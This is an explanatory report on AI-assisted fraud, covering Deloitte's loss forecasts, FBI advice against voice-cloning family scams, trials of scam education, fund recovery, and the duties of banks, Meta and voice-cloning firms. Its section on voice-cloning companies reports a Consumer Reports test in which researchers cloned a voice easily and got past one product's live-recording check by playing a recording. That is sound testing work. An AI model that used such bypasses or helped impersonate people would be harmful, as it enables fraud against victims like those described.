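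The method relied partly on judgement. Deloitte's staff scored each of the FBI's 26 crime types on how much generative AI might add to the risk. They then drew on past trends and their colleagues' experience to assume growth rates for the different types under conservative, base and aggressive scenarios. The article's last paragraph puts the figure at "as much as" $40 billion, which sounds like the upper end of the range.

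Deloitte's forecast assumes that AI increases losses, so citing it as evidence for that claim is circular. Its arithmetic is also slightly off. Deloitte gives the growth rate as 32% a year, but four years at that rate lead to $37 billion, and reaching $40 billion takes 34%.

| Year | Deloitte's forecast at 32% a year | All losses reported to the FBI | AI-related losses reported to the FBI |
|---|---|---|---|
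| 2023 | $12.3bn | about $12.5bn | no count |
| 2024 | $16.2bn | $16.6bn | no count |
| 2025 | $21.4bn | $20.9bn | $0.9bn |
| 2027 | $37.3bn (Deloitte says $40bn) | – | – |

Deloitte's forecast of $40 billion in losses in 2027 has done well so far as a forecast of all reported fraud. The total for 2025 was within 3% of the predicted path, though it would have to grow by 38% a year to reach $40 billion. AI-related losses alone would have to grow about 45-fold in two years to reach that figure, which looks extremely unlikely. The forecast's accuracy on total losses doesn't show that Deloitte was right about AI, because losses were already rising quickly and extending that trend would have worked about as well.

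In a later forecast, Deloitte covered frauds in which the victim is tricked into making the payment, which better match the scams in the June stories. Using FTC data, it expected losses to rise from $8.3 billion in 2024 to $14.9 billion in 2028 in its baseline scenario, or about 16% a year. That is half the growth rate in the better-known forecast.

Deloitte's 2024 article used business email compromise as its example of a fraud that AI could spread on a large scale, so losses from it are a more direct test of that assumption. Deloitte estimated that AI-driven email fraud alone could cost $11.5 billion by 2027 in the aggressive scenario. Losses from business email compromise of every kind grew by 13%, from about $2.7 billion in 2022 to $3.05 billion in 2025, while losses from all internet crime doubled.

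## The protective advice and whether it works

In June 2026, UNILAD Tech credited the FBI with advising people to distrust urgent demands for payment, limit the voice and video they post online, and report scams quickly. The FBI has recommended all three at one time or another, but the list probably came from elsewhere. Eight days earlier, Malwarebytes had published the same three tips and credited them to "government agencies and financial institutions".

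In its own longer list, from December 2024, the FBI advised people to agree on a secret word with their family, to hang up on anyone claiming to represent a bank or other organisation and ring a number they have looked up themselves, and to send no money, gift cards or cryptocurrency to anyone they know only online or by phone. It also advised them to limit recordings of themselves online "if possible", keep their accounts private and accept only followers they know. Two further tips, to look for flaws in pictures and listen closely to voices, require a skill that most people lack.

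None of those tips mentions urgency. The FBI warns about it in its "Take a Beat" campaign, which launched in August 2024, according to WTOP's *FBI wants you to ‘Take A Beat’ as cases of fraud* (2024). The page for the FBI's podcast episode *Fighting Fraud* explains that scammers create a false sense of urgency or isolation, so people should pause, assess the situation and talk to their relatives about fraud. In its annual report, the FBI advises reporting quickly, writing that "time is of the essence" after a fraudulent transfer.

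The three tips fairly summarize part of the FBI's advice, but they leave out the secret word and the return call, the two measures that check who is calling. Malwarebytes did mention checking identities through official channels earlier in its article.

From 15 to 26 June, the FTC and other agencies also ran a campaign called "Never Ever", about things that real agencies and companies never do. The FTC, for instance, never demands money or tells people to transfer it. Someone who remembers this can reject a fake official without judging how official the call sounds, but the advice doesn't help when the caller claims to be family.

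### A call from a "daughter"

In an invented example, Ruth, who is 71, answers a call from an unknown number. A young woman is crying and says, "Mum, I've had an accident." Ruth thinks it is her daughter, Emma, who is actually at work. A man takes over, says he is Emma's lawyer, and tells Ruth that Emma has injured someone and is in custody. He asks for $6,000 for bail within the hour, in gift cards or through a cryptocurrency ATM, and says she mustn't tell anyone.

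**Posting less** could have interrupted this fraud before the call by denying the caller a sample of Emma's voice. But the recordings are Emma's, so Ruth has little control over them. Emma's friends may also have posted videos of her, and a scammer can have a stranger cry and pretend to be Emma without any recording. Private accounts may help more by hiding who Emma's mother is. We found no study showing whether people who post less get fewer such calls.

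**Pausing** gives people time to question a demand before they pay. In CBS News' *FBI launches "Take a Beat" campaign to stop holiday scams*, FBI agent Zacharia Baldwin suggests that someone who is told a criminal has got into their bank account ask whether they even have an account at that bank. Ruth might ask whether a court would accept bail in gift cards.

A scammer's target may be too frightened to think of the protective advice. The FTC's *A Review of Scam Prevention Messaging Research* (2024), written by an advisory committee, cites experimental evidence that strong emotion can stop people from recalling earlier warnings. It also describes a field test in which people who had learned about scammers' tactics and the value of delaying and checking were much less likely to engage with a fraudulent offer later. The committee couldn't tell whether the advice to delay had contributed. Talking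 to another person seems to help, which would explain why a scammer posing as a lawyer wants secrecy.

**Hanging up and calling Emma** lets Ruth check the story itself. If Emma answers from her desk, the fraud fails, however convincing the voice was. The FBI and the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, wrote this tip with banks and other organisations in mind, but it suits relatives even better because Ruth already has Emma's number. She should use that number and not one the "lawyer" offers. A scammer can fake the number on an incoming call, but when Ruth dials Emma's number herself, she should reach Emma's phone.

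Calling back also avoids most of the harm from mistaking a real relative for a scammer. People who judged by ear, with the same accuracy as the listeners in the cloning experiments, would turn away about a third of their real relatives. If Ruth calls back and Emma really is in trouble, Emma has lost only a minute or two. Calling back fails if Emma doesn't pick up, as happened with the mother in Lawrence, Kansas. Ruth could then try Emma's workplace or a friend, or look up the police station's number.

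**A family code word** works while Ruth is still on the line. It also works when a return call wouldn't reach Emma because she has smashed her phone and borrowed a stranger's. But the "lawyer" can say that Emma is too upset to talk or has left the room. Ruth might blurt the word out, as parents in the older kidnapping calls blurted out their daughters' names. The real Emma might also forget the word when she needs help.

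Yaniv Hanoch, a fraud researcher quoted by Ohio State University, recommends safe words and suggests asking about a private memory. He warns that scammers can find many personal facts on social media, so a pet's name would be a poor choice.

No known trial has tested family code words, and the FBI cites none. The nearest evidence in the FTC's review is a 2003 AARP experiment on fraudulent telephone sales. People who made their own plan for ending a fraudulent sales call were less responsive to a staged call later, which is a reason to rehearse a code word as well as choose one. A trial of code words wouldn't be very hard to design. Researchers could ask half of a group of families to agree on a word, place simulated scam calls to all the families some weeks later, and count how many people asked for the word and how many paid.

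**Refusing to pay by gift card or cryptocurrency** is the last chance to stop the loss. Ruth could believe the whole story and still keep her money by following this rule. But the FBI's wording doesn't quite fit her situation, because it concerns payments to strangers and she thinks she is helping Emma. A better, later version in Deltaplex News' *FBI Warns of Rising Holiday Scams Driven by AI* is that people should send nothing to anyone they cannot verify.

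The scammer can get around the rule by asking for a different form of payment. Deborah Del Mastro sent cash transfers from shops, and the woman in Westlake handed over gold. The FTC's review mentions interviews with people who had paid scammers in gift cards. They had seen the warning signs in the shops, but the scammers had coached them to ignore the signs.

If Ruth remembers only one of these measures, it should be ringing Emma. It doesn't depend on her hearing, on anything the family arranged beforehand or on how the caller wants to be paid. In other frauds the choice is harder:

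| Measure | Virtual kidnapping | Romance or investment scam lasting months |
|---|---|---|
| Posting less | Doesn't stop a caller who uses an actress or a recorded scream | Irrelevant if the scammer poses as a celebrity or an invented person |
| Pausing | The caller keeps the victim on the phone and threatens violence | The victim has had weeks to think and still believes the story |
| Calling a known number | The victim is afraid to hang up, but someone else can call from another phone | The victim may know no number except the scammer's |
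| Code word | May expose the fake, unless the "child" speaks only briefly | The victim and the false friend have no shared past to test |
| Refusing gift cards and cryptocurrency | The caller can ask for a cash transfer | The victim wants to buy cryptocurrency |

The second phone could matter a great deal. If Del Mastro's husband had called Sarah at work, the ordeal might have ended hours sooner. This is easy to see afterwards, but the caller threatened the family to stop anyone from trying it.

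### Trials of education and warnings

People can only use this advice if they remember it. The FTC's committee found little research that tested scam warnings directly, so it borrowed findings from other fields, such as health campaigns. It also found that many people don't think the warnings are meant for them. In one survey of 2,000 adults, 83% thought they were less likely than others to fall for a scam.

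The best evidence that education changes real behaviour concerns fraud by post. *Calling All Fraud Fighters!* (Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 2,253 past victims, conducted with American postal inspectors. Compared with sending nothing, a mailed campaign reduced the share who responded to another postal scam within four months by five percentage points. If the campaign had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 3% of the time.

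*A Fraud Awareness Mail Campaign Significantly Reduces Rates of Revictimization* (DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues, 2024), an earlier abstract on the trial, reports that one letter cut repeat victimisation by 8.6%, while the same letter followed by five more mailings, two weeks apart, cut it by 22.4%. These look like relative reductions. If the 22.4% and the five-point drop describe the same result, about 22 in every 100 past victims responded again without any mailings, and about 17 in 100 did so after the full set. The single letter would then have stopped about two in 100 from responding again.

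Inspectors had detained mail on its way to scammers, and the researchers matched its return addresses with those in the trial, so they didn't have to rely on what people said they would do. Even with the full set of mailings, most of the people who would have responded again without them still did. The National Institute of Justice's *Mass Marketing Elder Fraud Intervention*, which describes interviews from the same project, reports that victims' reasons for starting and stopping varied so much that no single intervention was likely to suit them all.

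A warning to ordinary bank customers did worse. In September 2020, the Danish bank Spar Nord sent clients over 40 a message warning of callers who posed as the bank, the police or the tax authorities. It told clients to hang up and ring the bank if anyone asked for personal information. *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* (Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda, 2024) compared 247 fraud victims with 1,200 other clients, before and after the message and above and below the age cutoff, and found no significant effect.

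This study is the closest thing here to a field test of the advice to hang up, since in 149 of the 247 cases criminals got login details over the phone. But it shows only that the message didn't noticeably reduce fraud. Many clients may never have read it, and those who did hang up may have been safe. With so few victims, the study could also have missed a small benefit.

One of the bank's fraud experts told Jensen and colleagues about another difficulty. Banks and police warn people not to trust callers who say they are from a bank or the police, but someone who heeds the warning because it came from a bank may also obey a caller pretending to be from one.

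Personal warnings by phone have done better. Jensen and colleagues describe a 2014 trial in which volunteers rang 895 past fraud victims, and other callers tried a mock fraud on them two or four weeks later. The volunteers had warned some victims about that same fraud and others about a different one. Both warnings made people less susceptible, but only the warning about the same fraud seemed to lose its effect over time. Learning what scams have in common may therefore protect people better than memorising the details of one.

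Most other trials measure judgements about examples on a screen. Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2022), in *Can educational interventions reduce susceptibility to financial fraud?*, gave American adults a three-minute video or a short text about the persuasion techniques used in investment fraud. According to the USC Schaeffer Center's summary, both immediately made the 2,000 participants less interested in fraudulent investments. Six months later, the benefit remained only among people who had received a reminder after three months. This group was also nine percentage points more likely than the untrained group to answer all five quiz questions correctly, and its interest in legitimate investments hadn't fallen.

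In *ShieldUp!*, Roy, Narsi G and Mukherjee (2025) tested a 15-minute mobile game in a randomised trial with 3,000 people in India. Players worked through simulated scams and learned to recognise tactics such as false authority and time pressure. A second group spent about ten minutes on ordinary awareness videos and safety tips, and a third played a game unrelated to fraud. The scam game improved people's ability to recognise scams more than the awareness material did, and it kept that advantage after 21 days. Roy and colleagues call the effect moderate compared with the unrelated game. They planned the follow-up for only the first two groups, so the 21-day result doesn't compare the two games.

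Other benefits have faded faster. The FTC's review cites a small study in which people who had received a leaflet about tech support scams were no better at avoiding a staged scam two weeks later. Their ID holders also carried a warning, but more than half gave the fake caller a number from the back of the ID when asked.

Training can also make people more suspicious without making them more discerning. In *Spot the Scam* (2026), both younger and older adults became more likely to call an email a scam, but neither group got better at telling scam emails from real ones. In the Indian trial, the game and the awareness material both made people more wary of some genuine offers, though this had worn off after 21 days. Extra suspicion would do Ruth little harm if it made her ring Emma, but it could do more if it made her ignore a real fraud alert from her bank.

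People who already know about a scam seem to resist it better. *The Scammers’ Psychological Warfare* (Hanoch, Wood and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of people who had reported fraud, in which those who had heard of the scam beforehand were 80% less likely to respond. But people who read about scams may be more careful anyway, so this doesn't show that an awareness campaign would have the same effect.

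*Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* has the same limitation, because the researchers measured scam awareness but didn't teach it to anyone. Posing as a fictitious government agency, they contacted older people about a supposed breach of their retirement benefits. Of those contacted, 16.4% engaged without scepticism, and nearly three-quarters of these gave personal information. Scam awareness was among the traits linked to vulnerability.

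None of these trials used a cloned voice or a relative in distress. The results for letters and investment pitches probably apply best to slow frauds, in which people have time to remember what they learned. They are much less useful for predicting what Ruth would do while she thinks Emma is crying in a police station.

### Reporting and recovery

The FBI advises anyone who has paid a scammer by bank transfer to contact the bank at once and ask it to recall the money. It asks victims to file a complaint with IC3, whatever the amount, and to include full details of the transfer. The U.S. Postal Inspection Service also advises victims, in *The Scam May Be AI, But The Loss Is Real*, to stop talking to the scammer and keep all messages. Older people who need help with the form can call the Justice Department's Elder Justice Hotline.

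IC3's Recovery Asset Team may be able to use those details in the Financial Fraud Kill Chain, in which it asks the receiving bank to freeze the money. If the money has moved to a second account and the team knows where, the team can ask for a freeze there too. For transfers abroad, it works with the Treasury's financial crimes unit and FBI offices overseas.

In 2025 the Kill Chain handled 3,900 incidents, in which criminals had tried to take $1.164 billion. Banks froze $679.0 million of it, or 58%. The FBI calls this the "success rate", but it is the share of dollars frozen, not the share of victims who got their money back, and a few large freezes can raise it considerably. The average incident involved about $298,000, more than 14 times the average loss across all complaints to IC3.

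The Kill Chain handled about one incident for every 259 complaints, and the frozen money equals 3.3% of the $20.877 billion in reported losses. Many complaints involve no payment, or a payment that no bank can stop. In most Kill Chain cases, the victim noticed quickly, knew where the money had gone and had sent it through a bank. Hanoch and colleagues cite an estimate that 5% of scam victims recover any of their money, which is probably a better guide to the chances of someone who has just discovered they were scammed.

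The Kill Chain worked somewhat less well for older victims. It handled 642 incidents involving people aged 60 or over and froze $32.9 million of the $65.4 million involved, or 50%. The frozen money was 0.4% of the $7.748 billion that this age group reported losing. Investment scams accounted for 45% of the group's losses but only 64 of the 642 incidents the Kill Chain handled.

Cryptocurrency is a large part of the reason. Banks can freeze accounts they run, but not cryptocurrency sent to a digital wallet that only the criminal controls. The Postal Inspection Service says that such payments are difficult to trace but that an early report may give some chance of recovery, for example if a company that will cooperate still has the money. Victims of investment scams who paid by bank transfer have better prospects, and the FBI says the Kill Chain has reversed some of their payments.

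The 58% is therefore a particularly poor guide to AI-related losses. At least 74% of those losses came from complaints that also involved cryptocurrency, though some of these victims may have paid partly through banks. Gift card payments and cash transfers like Del Mastro's are also hard to recover.

Reporting can still help someone else, as Machtinger told the Wall Street Journal. In March 2025 an older person in Missouri who was buying a property sent more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account after receiving false instructions by email. The FBI had the account frozen. The following month it learned that a city government in Oregon had sent more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the freeze, the receiving bank checked with the city's bank, which recalled the money.

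### Operation Level Up

Ruth would discover the fraud as soon as she spoke to Emma. TribLive's *FBI tries new tack to thwart crypto crimes* explains that victims of investment scams may not discover it until they try to withdraw their supposed profits. Advice about suspicious calls is of little use to them while they believe their investments are making money.

In Operation Level Up, which began in January 2024, FBI and Secret Service agents look for people caught in ongoing cryptocurrency investment scams, partly through complaints to IC3. Agents then call the victims to warn them, according to Texas Border Business. Of the 3,780 people they notified in 2025, 78% did not know they were being scammed. Agents stopped one man from cashing out $750,000 of his retirement savings and one woman from selling her house to invest $500,000. They referred 38 people to specialists for suicide intervention.

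The FBI estimates that the calls saved victims $225.9 million in 2025, or about $60,000 each. By April 2026 the operation had notified almost 9,000 people and saved an estimated $562 million since it began, according to the IRS's *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests*. These estimates depend on how much victims would otherwise have sent, which nobody can observe, and the annual report doesn't explain the calculation. Some victims might have run out of money or become suspicious without the call. Even so, a call could clearly help someone who is about to sell their house, and a general warning would probably not have reached that person in time.

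The operation's estimated savings in 2025 were only about 3% of the $7.2 billion that people reported losing to cryptocurrency investment scams that year. A call doesn't always persuade victims to stop, either. FOX 26 Houston's *Operation Level Up* notes that some keep dealing with scammers even after reporting them.

The calls also look like the frauds the FBI warns about, so anyone who gets one should check with an FBI field office before trusting it.

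## What banks, platforms and AI companies should do

The FBI gives most of its advice to possible victims, but scammers usually use several companies' services before anyone loses money. In the invented case of Ruth, a voice-cloning company might have supplied Emma's fake voice, a telephone company connected the call, and a bank would have released the $6,000.

Calling a bank, platform or AI company responsible can mean that it caused the loss, that it could have prevented the loss most cheaply, or that it should pay. Who caused the loss is usually the easiest question to settle. Letters from Senator Maggie Hassan, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), describe a New York man who went to prison for his part in stealing about $20,000 from three New Hampshire families. The victims said the callers had used AI to imitate relatives. But most scammers are out of reach, so the dispute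 is about prevention and payment.

A company that has done nothing wrong may still be able to prevent a loss at low cost. That cost includes the trouble caused to honest people. Suppose a bank holds 1,000 suspicious payments of $5,000 for a day, and 50 of them are going to criminals. If every hold stops the fraud, the bank saves its customers $250,000. The delay is worthwhile if it costs the other 950 customers an average of less than about $263 each. If half the victims insist on paying the next day, that limit falls to about $132.

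There are two common reasons for making a bank refund Ruth. The bank can bear a $6,000 loss more easily than she can, and the prospect of paying may make it check transfers more carefully. The second reason applies only if better checks would have caught the fraud.

People in the dispute often switch from one meaning to another. Ruth Ray, who is in charge of economic crime at UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, complained that technology platforms profit from fraudulent adverts. Computer Weekly reports in *UK Finance ‘shocked but not surprised’ by rise in fraud* that she wants them to help fund joint work against fraud. Profit may be a good reason to make a platform pay, but it doesn't show that the platform could have recognised the advert as a scam. Winters (2025) separates the questions better in *Scamplified*, a report for the Consumer Federation of America. He accepts that AI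 companies aren't responsible for the existence of scams, but argues that most still do too little to limit how their products help scammers.

### Individuals and telephone companies

There is a good case for leaving prevention partly to individuals. Ruth can find out in one call that Emma is at work, which no bank or platform can do. Advice also costs little and leaves people free to send their money where they like.

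But the trials of education and warnings had modest results, and some victims are too frightened to remember what they learned. In testimony to the Senate Aging Committee in July 2026, Winters said that individual vigilance was no longer enough. He cited a survey in which 91% of older adults wanted platforms to reduce scam adverts. The pollsters had first told them how platforms profit from such adverts, which may have influenced their answers.

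In the Lawrence and Boone County cases, the victim's phone displayed a relative's number. The telephone company carrying such a call is better placed than a frightened parent to check whether it really came from that number. The company can also see when one number calls hundreds of strangers, as the older virtual kidnappers did. But pharmacies and schools call hundreds of people too, and listening to calls to tell the difference would be a serious intrusion.

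UK Finance reports that 66% of British fraud cases in which victims authorised the payment began online and 17% began through telecommunications networks. These are shares of cases, so they don't show where the most money was lost.

### Banks and refunds

A bank's great advantage is that it sees the payment. The victim's bank knows what that customer normally does and might question 18 transfers to someone posing as a film star. The receiving bank can notice when an account takes in a lot of money from strangers.

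Noticing a scam isn't always enough to stop it. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, his Senate testimony for the campaign group Consumer Reports, Brookman (2025) quotes a New York woman who went to her bank for $5,000 after a call from her "grandson". The teller told her it was a scam, but she didn't believe it because she was sure of the voice. Other victims arrive with a cover story, like the Westlake woman's home remodelling. When a bank refuses a transfer, some criminals send a courier for cash.

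If a scammer tricks Ruth into revealing her password and empties her account, US federal law generally requires her bank to refund her because she didn't authorise the transfer. It generally doesn't require a refund if the scammer persuades her to send the money herself, though the bank may still choose to refund her or manage to freeze the money in time.

Since October 2024, Britain has required banks to refund many victims of what it calls authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which the victim makes the transfer. When the scheme began, it covered up to £85,000 per claim and split the cost equally between the sending and receiving banks. The split gives the receiving bank a reason to look for criminals among its own customers. Banks can refuse to refund a victim who was grossly negligent, unless that person was vulnerable.

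Computer Weekly reports that banks reimbursed 88% of APP victims in 2025, paying £173 million. It also gives a figure of £576 million, which must be the total for all APP fraud, although the wording could mean only the cases from social media. If it covered only those cases, all APP fraud would have cost about £873 million. Adding £423.5 million in remote card fraud would bring the sum above the £1.28 billion that criminals stole through payment fraud of every kind.

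Refunds came to 30% of APP losses, which is hard to reconcile with the 88% figure for victims. The 88% comes from the Payment Systems Regulator and the losses from UK Finance, and they probably cover different payments. The scheme applies to transfers between British accounts, so it excludes money sent abroad. If the 88% is a share of eligible money, only about £197 million was eligible, roughly a third of APP losses.

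Refunds helped the people who got them, but it's less clear that they made banks better at stopping fraud. In 2025, the scheme's first full calendar year, APP losses rose by 19% and cases by 7%. These totals don't show whether losses would have risen faster without the scheme, or whether customers who expected a refund took less care.

British rules would have done little for Deborah Del Mastro, Abigail Ruvalcaba or the 93-year-old woman in Ohio, because none of them paid by transfer between two domestic bank accounts. The scheme also would not cover someone who moves money to a cryptocurrency account in their own name and then loses it. Since most AI-related losses involve cryptocurrency, an American copy of the scheme would probably not cover much of the money lost.

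British banks object that they are paying for other companies' failures. City AM's *UK Finance warns tech giants to step up in Britain’s fraud fight* says banks are the only companies in the chain with a legal duty to reimburse APP victims. David Postings of UK Finance compared this to expecting a goalkeeper to save every shot while the outfield players sleep. UK Finance says banks are often "the last line of defence".

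This is a good argument for making others share the cost, but a weaker one for relieving the banks, which can stop some scams even when others do nothing. City AM also reports that UK Finance's members spend £38 billion a year on compliance, much of it because of money-laundering rules. The £173 million in refunds is less than half a percent of that total.

Some of the companies have started to cooperate. In April 2025 the group Stop Scams UK announced pilots in which HSBC, NatWest and Santander share intelligence with Amazon, Google and Meta. Ray complains that the technology companies don't pay towards this kind of work.

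### Meta's income from scam advertisements

Investment scams cause most AI-related losses, and many start with an advert or a message on social media. A platform that removes an advert early may protect thousands of people, without having to persuade any of them that someone they trust is a criminal.

The best evidence of what one platform knew comes from a Reuters investigation published on 6 November 2025 and reprinted by Gulf Times as *Internal documents show Meta is earning a fortune*. Reuters reported that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, projected internally in late 2024 that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. Meta estimated in another internal document that users saw 15 billion scam adverts a day, and its staff circulated weekly reports on the "Scammiest Scammers".

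According to PPC Land, Meta banned advertisers outright only when it was at least 95% certain they were committing fraud, and charged those below the threshold higher prices. Refusing to ban below 95% in effect equates one wrongful ban with leaving 19 scammers in place (0.95 ÷ 0.05). That seems far too lenient when a wrongly banned advertiser loses some sales and scam victims may lose their savings. Meta could also have suspended doubtful advertisers while it checked who they were.

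The higher prices were meant to discourage fraud, and they probably drove away some scammers with thin margins. But a gang that takes $100,000 from each victim can afford expensive adverts. Meta then earns more from the scammers who do the most damage, which weakens its reason to remove them.

Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the documents gave a selective picture. He called the 10% estimate rough and too broad, because it included many legitimate adverts, and said that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by more than half in 18 months. His criticism of the estimate is plausible for an internal projection, but Meta didn't publish a corrected figure. The fall in reports is encouraging, though people only report the scams they recognise.

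In a December 2025 follow-up, Reuters reported that Meta's advertising revenue from China was roughly $18 billion in 2024, with about $3 billion of it from adverts for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other prohibited content (Fortune, 2025). Like Reuters' earlier figure, the $3 billion combines scams with other banned material. Winters did not make that distinction in his Senate testimony, where he said that Meta makes 10% of its revenue from "known scam ads alone".

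He also cited a narrower estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The group found that users had seen adverts from the top 30 Medicare scammers on Facebook 215 million times in a year, and that Meta had earned about $14.3 million from these advertisers. Almost three-quarters of the views were by people aged 65 or over.

The Consumer Federation of America sued Meta in April 2026 on behalf of Facebook users in Washington, DC, alleging that Meta knowingly allowed scam adverts and misled people about its safeguards. The title of a June blog post by the group gives an opponent's summary of Meta's defence: users can't sue, Meta makes no promises on safety and it has no duty to protect them (Consumer Federation of America, 2026). Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives Meta some legal basis for resisting the suit, since it generally shields online platforms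 from liability for what other people post.

### Voice-cloning companies

Voice cloning companies can act before a fake voice exists. In March 2025, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* described a test in which researchers used publicly available recordings of a colleague to try to clone the voice with six products. Brookman says they succeeded easily with four: ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo. These companies only asked users to tick a box, or make a similar declaration, to confirm that they had the right to clone the voice.

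The other two required more from users. Resemble AI required a recording made in real time, but NBC Miami reports that the researchers got past this by playing a recording from a computer. Descript asked for a spoken consent statement, which was harder to fake. Because Resemble AI had a check that could be bypassed, some reports say four products failed and others say five had weak safeguards.

Descript did worse on identifying its customers. Like Speechify, Lovo and PlayHT, it asked only for a name and an email address. Consumer Reports recommended also collecting payment card details, so that investigators could trace a fraudulent recording to a customer. It also wanted companies to watermark their audio, offer a tool for detecting it, and block phrases common in scams.

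Resemble AI told NBC that it had "robust safeguards", though the researchers had just bypassed one of them. ElevenLabs gave more detail about its safeguards, which Biometric Update's *'Hi mom, it's me'* lists as customer screening, a voice check, a block on cloning the voices of hundreds of public figures, and signed data embedded in each file to show where it came from.

These measures work better against some scams than others. The block on public figures could have stopped a clone of Steve Burton, but it wouldn't cover a private person like Sarah Del Mastro. Data attached to a file can help an investigator who has the file, but not Ruth, who would hear only the sound on her phone. A romance scammer with an invented identity doesn't need to clone anyone, and no consent check applies to the ready-made voices that companies offer, including the "hundreds of high quality flirty AI voices"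 that Hassan found on ElevenLabs' website.

Even if one company had a perfect safeguard, some criminals would move to another company. Winters notes that people with enough skill can also build their own tools with no moderation. Safeguards are still worthwhile, because forum users in the Cambridge research struggled with the restrictions on mainstream chatbots, and giving a spoken consent statement takes an honest customer perhaps a minute.

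Consent checks would reduce reported losses only slightly, because distress scams make up so little of the FBI's total. The case for the checks is that they are inexpensive and that the scam calls terrify people even when nobody pays. Platforms and the companies that handle cryptocurrency could prevent far larger losses.

In August 2025 Consumer Reports delivered a petition with more than 75,000 signatures to the FTC. The petition, described in Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down*, asked the agency to use its general power over unfair and deceptive practices to investigate companies that facilitate voice-cloning scams. It also asked the agency to resume work on a rule against impersonating individuals. The Independent's June 2026 story mentioned the petition but reported no later developments.

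In April 2026 Hassan wrote to ElevenLabs, LOVO, Speechify and VEED to ask how many users each had banned for fraud, and how many attempts to clone a voice without consent each had caught before and after producing the clone. Those numbers would be much better evidence of whether the companies' safeguards work than a list of the safeguards. ElevenLabs told Axios (*Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers*, 2026) that it blocks clones of celebrities and uses both automated and human review. The other three didn't immediately respond.

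On 27 July the Consumer Federation of America asked the FTC and state attorneys general to investigate Speechify. It alleged that the company still relied on little more than a tick-box 16 months after the Consumer Reports test. The federation announced no response from regulators.

### American rules and bills

No single federal law covers all of this. Several measures cover parts of it:

| Measure | What it covers | Latest known status |
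|---|---|---|
| FTC Impersonation Rule | Posing as a government body or a business | In force since 2024 |
| FTC proposal on individuals | Posing as a private person | Stalled in August 2025, when Consumer Reports asked the FTC to resume it |
| FCC ruling on robocalls | AI-generated voices in automated calls | In force since 2024 |
| FCC disclosure proposal | Callers would have to say that a voice is AI-generated | Proposed in 2024 |
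| AI Fraud Accountability Act | Using a digital impersonation to defraud someone | In a Senate committee in April 2026 |

The FTC's rule covers scammers who pose as FBI agents but not those who pose as a victim's grandson. Consumer Reports' *Let's stop the artificial intelligence scams!* (2025) pointed out that no federal law specifically banned cloning a person's voice without consent. Using a cloned voice to steal money was already a crime, so the lack of a specific ban mattered mainly for the companies that supply voice-cloning tools.

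The FTC has since made it harder to pursue such companies. In 2024 it acted against Rytr, whose AI service could write unlimited fake reviews, on the theory that a company can be liable for supplying the means of deception. According to Winters' testimony, the agency set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025, four months after the petition. Voice-cloning companies have a better defence than Rytr did, because film dubbing, audio editing and helping disabled people speak are obviously legitimate uses. But that defence is much less convincing for a company that won't check for consent.

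The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, banned AI-generated voices in robocalls after calls imitating Joe Biden's voice told New Hampshire voters to stay at home in January 2024. The man behind those calls faced a $6 million fine. Consumer Reports' *50,000 consumers support FCC AI robocall rulemaking* backed a further proposal to make callers disclose AI voices. Honest businesses would presumably comply, but someone pretending to be a kidnapped daughter would not. The rule might still give the authorities another charge to bring.

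Biometric Update's *AI voice fraud draws new congressional scrutiny* describes the AI Fraud Accountability Act, which senators from both parties introduced in March 2026. The bill would make it a crime to defraud someone using a convincing fake of a real or invented person, punishable by up to three years in prison. Since wire fraud already carries up to 20 years, the new penalty would add little deterrence. The bill may be more useful for giving the FTC power to act against this kind of fraud and for creating a working group, including banks, telephone companies and platforms, on how to detect and trace fakes.

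Another bill, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, would go further by exposing AI companies to lawsuits over what their systems produce. Winters supports the bill. It could give companies a strong reason to add safeguards, but courts would still have to decide how much of a loss to attribute to the tool. In many cases, nobody can establish that the voice was cloned.

None of these measures would give American victims a general right to a refund like the one in Britain. Victims can get some money back when the FTC wins a case. The FTC said in June 2026 that it had brought a dozen actions under the Impersonation Rule and obtained over $70 million for consumers. That is about 2% of what people reported losing to imposter scams in 2025 alone. The cases it listed were against businesses the agency could find and sue, such as debt-relief and health-insurance sellers.
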